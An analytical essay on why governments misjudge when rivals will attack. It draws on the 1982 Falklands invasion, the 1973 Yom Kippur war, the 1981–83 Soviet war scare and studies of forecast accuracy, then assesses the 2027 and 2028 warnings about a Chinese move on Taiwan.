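The British had good evidence that Argentina would not invade the Falklands before the middle of 1982. Argentine officials said an invasion would be unrealistic before the next southern summer. The British defence attaché in Buenos Aires was worried enough to circulate a warning on 2 March, but even he put the worst case in the second half of the year. An Argentine journalist close to the navy suggested that Argentina might seize the islands between the middle and the end of 1982. British intelligence reported that the navy would press for military action if there was no progress by the end of June, but that the president and the army were not considering it. The Committee of Privy Counsellors later asked all its witnesses whether they had expected an invasion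 at the beginning of April, and none had.

For much of this period, Argentina's leaders were working to a later date too. The junta wanted the islands before January 1983, the 150th anniversary of the British occupation, and according to *The Year of the Malvinas* it regarded force as a back-up in case diplomacy failed. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Malvinas Special Commission files* (2022) explain that in January 1982 the junta formed a small group to plan an invasion, whose members wrote their papers by hand for extra security. According to an Argentine government record, the marines' outline plan of 19 March set the landing for no earlier than 15 April. The Military Intelligence Museum puts the intended invasion in the autumn and adds that the planners had expected six months to prepare but got six days. These dates are compatible if April was only a planning date and the junta meant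 to wait longer.

On the day the marines' commander approved that plan, a party of Argentine scrap workers landed from a naval transport on South Georgia, a British island east of the Falklands, and someone raised the Argentine flag. Britain sent its ice-patrol ship, HMS Endurance, with marines to remove them. The junta could now either back down, which would have been humiliating, or face a confrontation that might bring more British ships to the area. It first brought its planning forward, according to a note in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Rattenbach Enquiry files*, and on 26 March it decided to invade. At that meeting the junta's Military Committee (1982) told the foreign minister to delay his reply to the British ambassador and to avoid diplomatic problems until 1, 2 or 3 April.

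The British inquiry, which didn't have these minutes, thought the junta had probably given the order on 31 March or 1 April, and that violent demonstrations in Buenos Aires on the night of 30 March had influenced the decision. The minutes make that unlikely, although the unrest may have made the operation harder to call off. In the CIA's *Telegram From the Central Intelligence Agency to Multiple Recipients* (1982), an Argentine naval officer said the date had been set at least seven days ahead, which also suggests an earlier decision.

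Some writers think the junta decided to invade much earlier. PRI's *Reevaluating the Falklands War* (2011) reports that Juan B. Yofre, a former Argentine intelligence chief, argued that the junta plotted the invasion months in advance to hold a divided country together, and that South Georgia did not cause it. A press article described in Hansard (1983) similarly alleged that the junta set up a working group in January, planned to invade later in the year, moved the date to May and then moved it again because of South Georgia. The British government replied that the article gave no sources, and that even if it was true, the decision to invade on 2 April had still come very late. The Argentine files support the outline of the story and suggest that both explanations are partly right, in that the junta had long been preparing to use force and South Georgia determined the timing.

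Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, earlier than Britain had expected but before Britain was at its most vulnerable. Under its 1981 defence review, Britain planned to shrink its surface fleet, withdraw the patrol ship HMS Endurance and sell the aircraft carrier HMS Invincible. According to the Comms Museum, the Argentines took such cuts as a sign that Britain had little interest in the South Atlantic. If they had waited a year, Britain would have found it much harder to send a force to retake the islands. Argentina was also still waiting for most of the Exocet anti-ship missiles it had ordered from France. Britain sent two carriers, including Invincible, and recovered the islands in June.

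### Why a rival may not wait for its best date

A rival with a poor chance of winning may still act if it expects its chances to get worse, as Japan did in 1941. This can surprise targets, who usually expect an attack only when the rival has what it would need for a good chance of winning.

Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of getting what it wants this year. If it receives new aircraft, its chance will rise to 60%, but if it doesn't, the chance will fall to 10%. A target that sees only the 60% will expect the rival to wait for the aircraft. If q is the rival's estimate of the probability that they will arrive, waiting gives it an overall chance of

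0.6q + 0.1(1 − q).

This is below 30% whenever q is below 40%. A rival that loses hope of getting the aircraft therefore has a reason to attack at once, just when the target may feel safest because the aircraft are not arriving. Egypt was in roughly this position in 1972, except that Sadat also settled for a more limited goal, which improved his chances with the weapons he had.

The Argentine junta's military prospects would improve over the coming year as Britain cut its navy, but they could worsen within weeks if more British ships arrived. The junta was not confident it could wait for the cuts, so it acted before them. It also thought Britain would not fight for the islands, in which case the size of the British fleet in 1983 would hardly matter.

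Germany fits this pattern less well, because it was not the weaker side in the summer of 1941. Hitler thought his window of opportunity would close as the Red Army recovered and the United States armed. He was also confident of winning within months, so he saw little reason to fear a long war on two fronts. A target can therefore misjudge a strong rival in the same way as a weak one, by overlooking how the rival expects its own position to change.

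Reasons to hurry are not enough to predict an attack, however. Sadat had publicly promised that 1971 would be the decisive year, but it passed without a war. Argentina had long been impatient about the Falklands. In both cases, an analyst who forecast war whenever a rival had reasons to hurry would have been wrong for years. The warning is more serious when the rival also has a plan that could gain something worthwhile with the forces it already has, as Egypt did by 1973. Britain kept only a small detachment of marines on the Falklands, so Argentina had always been able to seize the islands, and the military balance was little help in predicting when it would.

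### False alarms

Targets are often slow to respond because they have responded before and nothing happened. In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on higher alert into the summer, which cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds. When no attack came, Zeira seemed to have been right, so his opinion carried more weight in October. But Egypt may have considered attacking in May and then postponed it, in which case the warnings had some basis.

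Britain had a similar experience. In November 1977, during an earlier period of tension, it secretly sent a small naval force to the South Atlantic, and Argentina did not attack. On 5 March 1982 an official told the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, about this. Carrington asked whether the Argentines had known of the ships and did not pursue the matter when told they had not, presumably because a force Argentina knew nothing about could not have deterred it. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that British officials had been too influenced by the long history of Argentine threats, none of which had led to a serious confrontation, though it found this understandable.

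A hypothetical example shows why repeated alarms can reasonably lower a government's guard. Suppose a new source warns of an attack. The government thinks it equally likely that the source is good, in which case half its warnings come true, or poor, in which case only one in 20 does. If being caught unprepared would cost ten times as much as mobilising, and mobilising would prevent that loss, the government should mobilise whenever it puts the chance of attack above 10%. Each false alarm makes it more likely that the source is a poor one:

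| False alarms so far | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 8% |

The government should respond to the first four warnings and ignore the fifth. If the fifth is true, ignoring it will look foolish afterwards, even though the government weighed the evidence correctly each time. The rival can exploit this by staging false alarms, as Egypt did with its repeated military exercises.

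The calculation can overstate the number of false alarms because it counts every warning that wasn't followed by an attack. If the rival called off an attack because the target mobilised, the warning was correct. The target will rarely know this, so it may stop trusting a source whose warning helped prevent an attack.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a surprise attack would do 30 times as much harm as mobilising, the government should act on any chance above about 3%, and four false alarms would not justify ignoring a fifth warning. Israel in 1973 was arguably closer to this second case, since it had few soldiers on the canal and needed its reserves to hold the Syrian front. Its intelligence estimate is therefore easier to excuse than its decision to rely on that estimate for so long.

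Mobilising can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, as Stalin feared in 1941. In September 1981 the British chiefs of staff approved a paper on how to deter a full-scale invasion of the Falklands. Deterrence would take an aircraft carrier, four destroyers or frigates, perhaps a nuclear-powered submarine and enough troops to bring the garrison up to a brigade. The chiefs thought this would be very expensive and might provoke an invasion before the ships arrived. If the islands were already occupied when the force got there, it might not be able to retake them.

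Distance made the problem worse. Surface ships needed about three weeks to reach the Falklands and submarines about two. According to the Committee of Privy Counsellors, a deterrent force would have had to sail around 5 March to be in place by 2 April. The junta did not decide to invade until 26 March, so even if Britain had learned of the decision immediately, it would have been too late to deter the invasion with ships from home. Britain would have had to act before the decision, on a judgement that Argentina was becoming dangerous.

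### When the warning is right

From late 2021, American and British intelligence warned that Russia was preparing the large attack on Ukraine that it launched in February 2022. French intelligence saw the same troops but thought an invasion was unlikely, because conquering Ukraine would do Russia far too much damage and Russia had other options. This was much like the Israeli mistake in 1973. The French judged correctly that the war would badly damage Russia, but Russia's leaders apparently expected a quick victory.

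The Americans did better partly because they had good information about Russia's plans and gave it more weight than their own view of what would be sensible for Russia. They still could not be sure of the day. In mid-February, officials named the 16th as a possible date, and some people mocked them when it passed, but Russia invaded on the 24th. If Vladimir Putin had changed his mind that week, many would now remember the warning as a false alarm. The warning did not prevent the war, but it gave Ukraine's supporters time to send weapons and prepare sanctions.

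Predictions that a rival will not attack get little attention when they prove correct. British analysts first reassessed the threat to the Falklands in 1965 and thought an Argentine assault unlikely. Anyone who predicted no full-scale invasion was right for the next 17 years, until Argentina invaded in 1982. A rule that a rival will not move before some condition is met may give correct predictions for years before it fails.

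### Who is to blame?

Official inquiries tend to look for people or procedures that failed. In 1974 Israel's Agranat Commission blamed military intelligence for holding to its conception too stubbornly, and recommended removing Zeira and several other officers, including Elazar. The British inquiry held that the government could not have foreseen the invasion and that no individual should be blamed for misjudging how the dispute would develop. But it found that Foreign Office officials should have drawn ministers' attention more effectively to Argentina's changed attitude after talks in New York in February 1982.

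In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent strategic failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms lose their effect over time. He put most of the blame for major failures on the psychology of leaders, who often receive correct estimates and dismiss them.

Barbarossa supports him fairly well. Stalin rejected many correct warnings, though Golikov made this easier by telling him which ones to disbelieve. The 1973 war fits less well, because the analysts were the most confident that there would be no attack, and Israel's leaders mostly deferred to them. The two explanations are hard to separate in the British case. The intelligence assessment of July 1981 said that Argentina might act swiftly and without warning if it lost hope of a peaceful transfer. Officials considered updating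 the assessment at least four times between November 1981 and March 1982, and each time before March they decided that nothing important had changed. The cabinet's defence committee did not meet to discuss the islands until 1 April. The analysts had described the danger, but neither they nor the ministers reassessed whether it was now close.

Betts also thinks that the usual remedies are either impractical or create new problems. Worst-case analysis, for example, would produce more of the false alarms that teach leaders to ignore warnings. A devil's advocate can argue against the prevailing view, but leaders can learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this after 1973, and Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. A CIA review of one of Betts's later books describes a similar trade-off in a 2005 proposal for new centres that would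 bring analysts from different agencies together. Betts objected that such centres reduce competition between analysts and become large bureaucracies themselves.

His argument is persuasive about surprise in general, but it shouldn't excuse every case. Even though governments can't prevent every surprise, they can still make avoidable mistakes. Israel could have reconsidered its condition once it had reason to think that Sadat was planning a smaller war. The Agranat Commission was right to criticise its failure to do so, even if a different set of analysts might have failed in some other way.

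If Betts is right, a government should also rely less on warning and keep enough forces in place to survive a surprise attack. That is expensive, and before 1982 no British government was willing to pay for a large garrison on the Falklands or for a longer runway that might have allowed reinforcement by air. After the war, Britain built a new air base on the islands and stationed a much larger force there.

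## Why do the errors recur: psychology, organisations or reasonable caution?

American officials expected too many Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and too few in the mid-1960s, and in the late 1970s they thought the missiles were more accurate than they were. Thin evidence accounts for some of this. But people may also misread rivals because of how they think, or work for organisations that prefer certain answers. And a date that looks like a mistake may have been a sensible precaution. These explanations lead to different expectations:

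| Main cause | Which way estimates should err | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Early or late, depending on what the person already believed | Giving the same evidence to people with other beliefs |
| Organisations | Towards whatever helps the organisation making the estimate | Asking someone with nothing to gain |
| Caution | Early, and by more when being caught unready would cost more | Asking the same person for a best guess instead of a safe date |

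### Beliefs, impressions and time

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information to what they already believe. Two observers can therefore see the same action by a rival and become more confident in opposite conclusions. He also thought governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is.

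Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), studied which evidence leaders and intelligence services use. She drew on more than 30,000 documents about British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions of the other side's leaders, while intelligence services mostly counted weapons.

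Both habits led the British to expect war too late. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, thought on 9 March 1939 that Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. German troops occupied Prague six days later. The British chiefs of staff had estimated in April 1938 that Germany, expanding at a steady rate, would not be prepared for war before January 1942. Their count of German forces may have been reasonable, but Hitler did not wait until 1942. In November 1938 the British military attaché in Berlin came much closer, predicting war in the autumn of 1939.

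Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American estimates. Analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions to predict future Soviet forces, then used the predicted forces as evidence of those intentions. An analyst who assumes that a rival will build as many missiles as it can will predict a huge force, and may then conclude that only an aggressor would want one.

Her study is better evidence of how people reach their estimates than of how often those estimates are wrong, because she did not try to establish whether each side had judged the other correctly. All her cases involve democracies judging dictatorships.

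Leaders can also judge a threat correctly and still respond too late. Edelstein (2017), describing his book *Over the Horizon*, writes of "now-or-later dilemmas", in which leaders must choose whether to take on the burden of dealing with a threat at once or put it off. Britain faced this choice over Germany in the 1920s and was too absorbed in its economic problems to deal with a distant threat. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, Edelstein thinks rising and established powers often have opposite time horizons, so a rising power that is willing to wait can cooperate with an established one that wants gains now.

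Suppose leaders discount a future loss by 20% for each year until it occurs. A loss of 100 ten years away counts as about 11 today, but as 64 once it is two years away. These leaders may do little for eight years and then treat the threat as urgent, although their forecast never changed. An outsider could easily mistake this for a failure to see the threat coming.

Two rivals can both think time is against them, perhaps because people weigh losses more heavily than gains. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people typically gave a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain. Suppose that in one year side A gains 10 points on side B in missiles but falls back 8 points in bombers. A is now 2 points better off and B is 2 points worse off. But if both count losses double, A feels 6 points worse off and B feels 12 points worse off. The experiments were about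 gambles for money, so they are only weak evidence of how governments weigh military gains and losses.

### Budgets, blame and secrecy

Organisations that want money for new weapons benefit when the threat looks large and close. During the missile gap, the US Air Force predicted more Soviet missiles than the army and navy did from much the same evidence, and it would operate most of the new American missiles. The difference is hard to explain by caution alone, since all three services would have suffered from a surprise attack. But the air force may also have believed its own figures, because people who spend their careers on missiles may come to see them as the natural way to fight a war.

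A rival's organisations also defend their budgets, and this can mislead the analysts watching them. In 1995 a Pentagon contractor, BDM, finished a study based on interviews with former Soviet defence officials. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports BDM's finding that the Soviet defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. Industry officials objected to calls for fewer missiles, saying that cuts would cause unemployment. BDM concluded that American analysts had mistaken the resulting build-up for a sign of aggression, which is the kind of error Jervis described.

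Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully convinced that the industry had so much influence. The interviewees were recalling events from years before, and the military officers among them had an obvious reason to blame the factories.

Intelligence agencies also have to think about blame. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that underrating a big event usually does an analyst more harm than overrating one. They add that after a public failure, the easiest response is to avoid repeating the last mistake. An agency that has missed a threat will then raise more alarms, and one that has exaggerated a threat will raise fewer, but neither will get better at telling real threats from false ones. American estimates of Soviet missiles swung back and forth in roughly this way, though new evidence and new officials also played a part.

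Secrecy also biases each side towards believing it is behind, because each knows more about its own problems than about its rival's. Suppose two rivals have equally good programmes, each with ten major parts, four of which are in serious trouble. If each side knows about all four of its own problems but detects only one of its rival's, it will think the rival has nine parts working to its own six.

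A government could correct for this by assuming its rival has about as many hidden problems as it does. But secrecy can also hide strengths, as it did when the Soviets were building their first atomic bomb with a stolen design. Assuming that a quiet rival was struggling would have made the American estimate of that programme even worse.

### When an early date is the right one

Suppose a government has to choose a date by which its defences will be ready. Each year they are unready after the threat arrives causes a loss of 4, and each year they are ready before it arrives causes a loss of 1, mainly in upkeep. Let F be the chance that the threat arrives before the chosen date.

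If the government moves the date back slightly, it pays at a rate of 4 with probability F and saves at a rate of 1 with probability 1 − F. Delay is worthwhile as long as 4F is less than 1 − F, which is true until F reaches 20%. The best date is therefore the one with a 20% chance that the threat arrives before it. If being unready costs k times as much as being ready too soon, the rule is

F = 1 ÷ (1 + k).

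The table applies this to a bell-curve forecast centred on year 10, with about a two-thirds chance that the threat arrives between years 6 and 14.

| Cost of a year unready, compared with a year ready too soon | Chance that the threat arrives before the best date | Best planning date |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Year 10 |
| Twice as much | 33% | Year 8.3 |
| Four times as much | 20% | Year 6.6 |
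| Nine times as much | 10% | Year 4.9 |

The four planners' dates are up to five years apart, although they all have the same forecast. Greater uncertainty also makes the best date earlier. If the two-thirds range widens to run from year 4 to year 16, the planner for whom being late is four times as bad as being early should be ready by about year 5 instead of year 6.6. Knowing less about a rival can therefore be a good reason to prepare sooner, even without new reason to expect an earlier attack.

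The forecast gave an 80% chance that nothing would happen by year 6.6, so if nothing has happened by then, the forecast has not failed. The date misleads people when officials or journalists repeat it as the year when an attack is likely. This mistake can be dangerous if it affects a decision to attack. In the earlier example, a declining state that expected to keep its advantage for ten years on average did best to wait. If it mistook the 4.9 years in the last row for that average, it would put the chance of losing its advantage at about 20% a year, above the 17% threshold, and attack.

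A record of planning dates can show whether planners were being cautious in this way. If they set each date at the 20% point, the threat should arrive before the date about one time in five. For unrelated threats, five dates in a row would pass without the threat arriving about a third of the time by chance, but 20 in a row would do so only about 1% of the time. A run that long would suggest that the planners were exaggerating the threat, or that they thought being unready was far more than four times as bad as being ready too early. Caution can't explain estimates that were too late, such as the American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb.

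### The war scare of 1981–83

In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union both felt exposed to a first strike. The Americans worried about their Minuteman silos. Yarhi-Milo reports that in mid-1979 the National Security Council warned that the nuclear balance was worsening faster than expected.

Soviet leaders saw the weaknesses of their own forces. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990) reports that Soviet bombers needed many hours or even days to prepare, and that only 15 to 18% of the country's missile submarines were on patrol or on the way there. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American government was preparing for war and might strike first. Soviet intelligence officers abroad were soon looking for signs of an attack.

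The KGB also used a computer model, called VRYAN after the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack, to compare the two countries' power. The model set American power at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40, and by 1984 the model put it at 45. That figure was less precise than it looks, because it depended on the weight given to each military, political and economic factor, and the KGB had reportedly chosen factors it thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any war plans on the model.

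Late in 1983 NATO began to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that the missiles would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, but it was actually 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. That November, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

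Both countries could be exposed at the same time, because each had forces that a first strike might destroy, but power couldn't be shifting against both at once. The American warning dates from 1979 and the Soviet figure of 45 from 1984, so the American build-up in between might have reversed the balance. But the American fear also rested on estimates that overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

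The weakness of the American silos even added to Soviet fears. Soviet officers saw in satellite photographs that the silos were close together and relatively poorly protected. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the officers concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike.

### How real was the scare?

In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies said they believed strongly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later reviewed hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. It concluded in 1990 that the Soviet fear had probably been real and that the evidence available in 1984 had not justified the agencies' confidence. It also admitted that part of its own confidence came from information the analysts did not have in 1984.

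The best argument that the Soviets' fear was real is that they acted on it at the expense of their economy. In June 1984 CIA director William Casey wrote to Reagan that some Soviet measures were too costly to be political bluster. The army had stopped helping with the harvest, for example, and some factories had switched from making tractors to making tanks.

But the agencies remained divided. In December 1987 they judged that Soviet leaders had generally not considered a surprise attack in peacetime a serious prospect. A year later they noted that the Soviets had not taken some of the precautions expected of a government that feared attack. The historian Simon Miles, who used Warsaw Pact archives, argued in 2020 that Able Archer had not brought the two sides close to war. The evidence that Soviet leaders feared falling behind over several years is much stronger than the evidence that they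 expected an attack in November 1983.

Preparing for an attack doesn't show that a government expects one, because a cautious government may prepare for an attack it thinks very unlikely. In 1981 the Soviet navy ordered submarines under repair to be ready to launch within 48 hours instead of eight days. The order would make sense if the navy thought an attack was near, but also if it put the chance at 1% and thought the loss would be enormous.

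The organisational explanation has better evidence, at least for the KGB. From February 1983, its officers in NATO countries had to report every two weeks on signs of a nuclear attack, even if they had nothing new. The political officers in London did not believe an attack was imminent, but the London office sent alarming reports anyway to satisfy Moscow. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who later defected to Britain, said that such reports reinforced the fears at headquarters. Those fears could therefore grow even if no officer in London misread the evidence.

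Psychology probably affected the American side more. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American attack, because he thought they knew the idea was preposterous. The board warned that analysts who look for a single firm conclusion are likely to assume that the other side thinks as they do.

### Forecasts that were mostly right

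If these errors came from unavoidable habits of mind, intelligence forecasts should be poor in general. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, tested this with 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011, mostly about the Middle East and Africa. Each forecast had a numerical probability, and outside experts determined what had happened.

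The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases and were well calibrated. Their average Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), was 0.074. An analyst who always said 50% would score 0.25.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, would have reduced the average calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were most underconfident when the question was difficult or important. Their caution moved their estimates towards 50%, whereas a cautious planner who picks an early date is choosing the more alarming estimate.

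About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, and another group of forecasts had no numbers. Mandel and Barnes left both groups out of their main results, but the scores were still good when they roughly adjusted for the omissions.

Tetlock and Mellers raised more serious objections. In the Canadian study, 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while an earlier study by Tetlock, in which experts did much worse, included many that looked five years ahead or more. The experts who rated the difficulty of the Canadian questions could also have already known the answers. A later study by the Canadian researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration in those it could score. It found no support for the idea that the good results came mainly from easy topics. This answers the objection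 about difficulty better than the one about how far ahead the forecasts looked.

Short-term forecasts can be accurate and still give little warning. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at 5% in each of 20 half-year periods, and war comes in the last one. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since war came once in 20 periods, but they gave the government no more reason to prepare in one half-year than in another. To predict when the danger will peak, an analyst has to forecast how it will rise and fall over several years.

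The Canadian results still make it hard to argue that analysts are hopelessly biased. The unit also had no weapons programme to defend, so its accuracy is consistent with organisational interests causing many of the worst errors. A direct test would compare its long-range forecasts with those of an armed service on the same questions.

### What improves a forecast of timing?

The easiest improvement is to give a range of dates with probabilities. Using the bell curve above, an analyst could report a 20% chance that the threat arrives by about year 7, a 50% chance by year 10 and an 80% chance by about year 13. Officials could then choose their own planning date, and everyone could see that it was not the most likely date.

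Stating odds as numbers also prevents some misunderstandings. In 1961 American military planners thought the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success. In their written assessment they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. But a numerical range can still be far too narrow, and nobody will find out unless someone checks it against events.

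*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. Forecasting tournaments suggest that they could learn a lot by doing so. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. People were more accurate if they had training in probability or worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Tetlock and Mellers report that randomised experiments in the tournament let researchers test such methods, and that the best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts.

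Predicted peak dates are much harder to score, because they lie years ahead and nobody directly observes the moment of greatest exposure. Analysts can score predictions of earlier steps, such as when a rival will test a missile or launch a ship, but they learn less from those scores about what the rival's leaders intend to do with their weapons.

Rival teams have a mixed record. Team B, the outside panel of 1976, helped make the American estimate of Soviet missile accuracy worse. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board did not recommend more competition of this kind, because it did not want estimates to become a contest in advocacy. The successful tournament teams differed in that their members cooperated and events showed whether they were right.

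The board wanted analysts to describe each major explanation of a rival's behaviour, give it a rough probability and state how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could have thought Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda and still advised against provocative exercises, in case it was not. This keeps the forecast separate from the precaution, but it gives whoever estimates the harm a lot of influence. If being unready does 99 times as much harm as being ready too soon, the planning rule sets the date early enough that the threat has only a 1% chance of arriving first. An official who wants an early date can therefore get one by raising the estimate of harm, without changing the forecast.

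## What do the dated warnings about Taiwan and Iran show?

We can't judge whether the dated warnings about Taiwan and Iran were right without knowing what each one predicted. The year 2027, which many people associate with a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, began as a target for China's military readiness, and American commanders now use it as a planning date for their own forces. Warnings about Iran are ambiguous in a similar way, because a country can be a week from having enough uranium for a bomb but a year or more from having a bomb it could use.

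### How six years became 2027

In early March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told an online forum that the military balance was becoming less favourable to the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Pacific commander warns China could move to take Taiwan* (2021) summarised his message as saying that the United States had a window of about five years to deter China. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 9 March, Senator Dan Sullivan asked him about the timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. According to the transcript, Davidson replied that Taiwan was one of China's ambitions and that the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years".

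In that exchange Davidson mentioned neither an invasion nor the year 2027. A threat can be manifest once a country is able to attack, whether or not it does. But the Taipei Times (2021) began its report by saying that China could invade within six years, and most people understood Davidson that way. The year 2027 is also the centenary of the People's Liberation Army, and the Chinese Communist Party had already set a modernisation goal for it.

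Beijing accused Davidson of exaggerating the threat to inflate the American defence budget. He did have a budgetary reason to name an early date. A few minutes before he gave it, Sullivan had asked whether he needed the full $4.6 billion for a programme to strengthen American forces in the Pacific, and he had said yes. But this is weak evidence that he was wrong, since China's forces were growing quickly and someone who believed in the danger would also have asked for the money.

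Other officials soon tried to separate readiness from intent. In June 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Xi Jinping wanted the ability to seize Taiwan by 2027 instead of 2035, but that this goal was not a decision to attack. In February 2023 the CIA director, William Burns, said that Xi had ordered the military to be ready by 2027 for a successful invasion, but that this didn't mean he had decided to invade in that year or any other.

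Some officers went further. Admiral Michael Gilday, the head of the US Navy, said in October 2022 that he could not rule out an attack on Taiwan that year or the next. In a memo that leaked in January 2023, the air force general Mike Minihan wrote that he had a gut feeling the United States would fight China in 2025. Minihan's forecast was wrong, whereas Gilday had only said that an attack was possible.

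### From 2027 to 2028

In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies reported that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. According to Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat*, the 2024 and 2025 assessments had described China's growing capabilities but had not addressed whether it planned to use force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, notes that the new assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns's statement. It is consistent with the statement itself, because a government can order its army to be ready without planning to use it.

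The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) points out that the public version did not explain its reasoning. It was released while President Trump was taking a softer line on China, and the Washington Times (2026) reported that some China experts thought it was faulty. Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain quoted by Fox News, objected that Xi could change his mind overnight, so it was better to watch where China was putting its money and materials. His objection is a good reason to keep preparing, but watching China's spending is little help with dates, since China would buy much the same ships for an attack in 2027 as for one in 2032.

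In October, anonymous American officials told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. The Straits Times' version of the report, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), says that Xi has not withdrawn his readiness goal but that his anti-corruption campaign has slowed the military's progress toward it. Only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, still had active members, one of them Xi. The officials also thought Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 presidential election. They expected the danger to grow if the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth term in a row.

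In November, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, also spoke of 2028. Il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d'assalto e lo spettro dell'invasione* reports that he thought a postponement was possible but the danger remained. He disagreed with the Americans about the reason, because he considered China very well prepared despite the purges.

The 2027 date came from a forecast of what China's military would be able to do, while the 2028 date depends mainly on whether Xi loses hope of getting Taiwan without a war. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called the next 24 months a critical window. *The Next Two Years Are Key for Cross-Strait Relations* (United Daily News, 2026) reports that the commission expects Xi to have a stronger military in 2028 but less confidence in political and economic pressure, which it thinks could lead him to try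 a quarantine or blockade. Argentina's junta was in a similar position in 1982, when it gave up on talks before its military chances were at their best.

American commanders have kept the old date anyway. General Ronald Clark, who leads the US Army in the Pacific and was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021, said in October 2026 that his command was still working towards 2027. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that he called it a deadline for being prepared, not a forecast of war. His statement is therefore compatible with that of the American diplomat Michael DeSombre, who had said earlier that month that investors were overestimating the risk of a conflict by 2027, according to the Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026).

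### Is a power most dangerous when it stops growing?

The political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley give a reason to expect trouble in the 2020s that doesn't depend on Davidson's date. In *Danger Zone* (2022) they argue that a rising power is most dangerous when its growth is ending. Years of rapid growth give it a strong military and large ambitions. Then the economy slows, rivals begin to unite against it, and its leaders realise they may never get what they want by waiting. They become more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad while they still have the strength.

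Brands and Beckley think that China has reached this point. Its working-age population is shrinking, its debts are large, and its growth has fallen from about 14% in 2007 to around 5%. Its military is still benefiting from earlier investment, while the United States is retiring old ships and aircraft before their replacements arrive. In the 2030s, new American and Taiwanese weapons should improve Taiwan's defences. They therefore place China's window of opportunity in the middle and late 2020s, even though its economy may keep growing slowly for decades.

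Their historical evidence includes Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, but these cases are weak evidence that a slowing economy makes leaders expect to lose ground. Leaders in both countries did expect to lose ground, but Germany's economy was still growing quickly in 1914, and its generals feared Russia's rise, not a German slowdown. Japan's leaders were reacting to an oil embargo.

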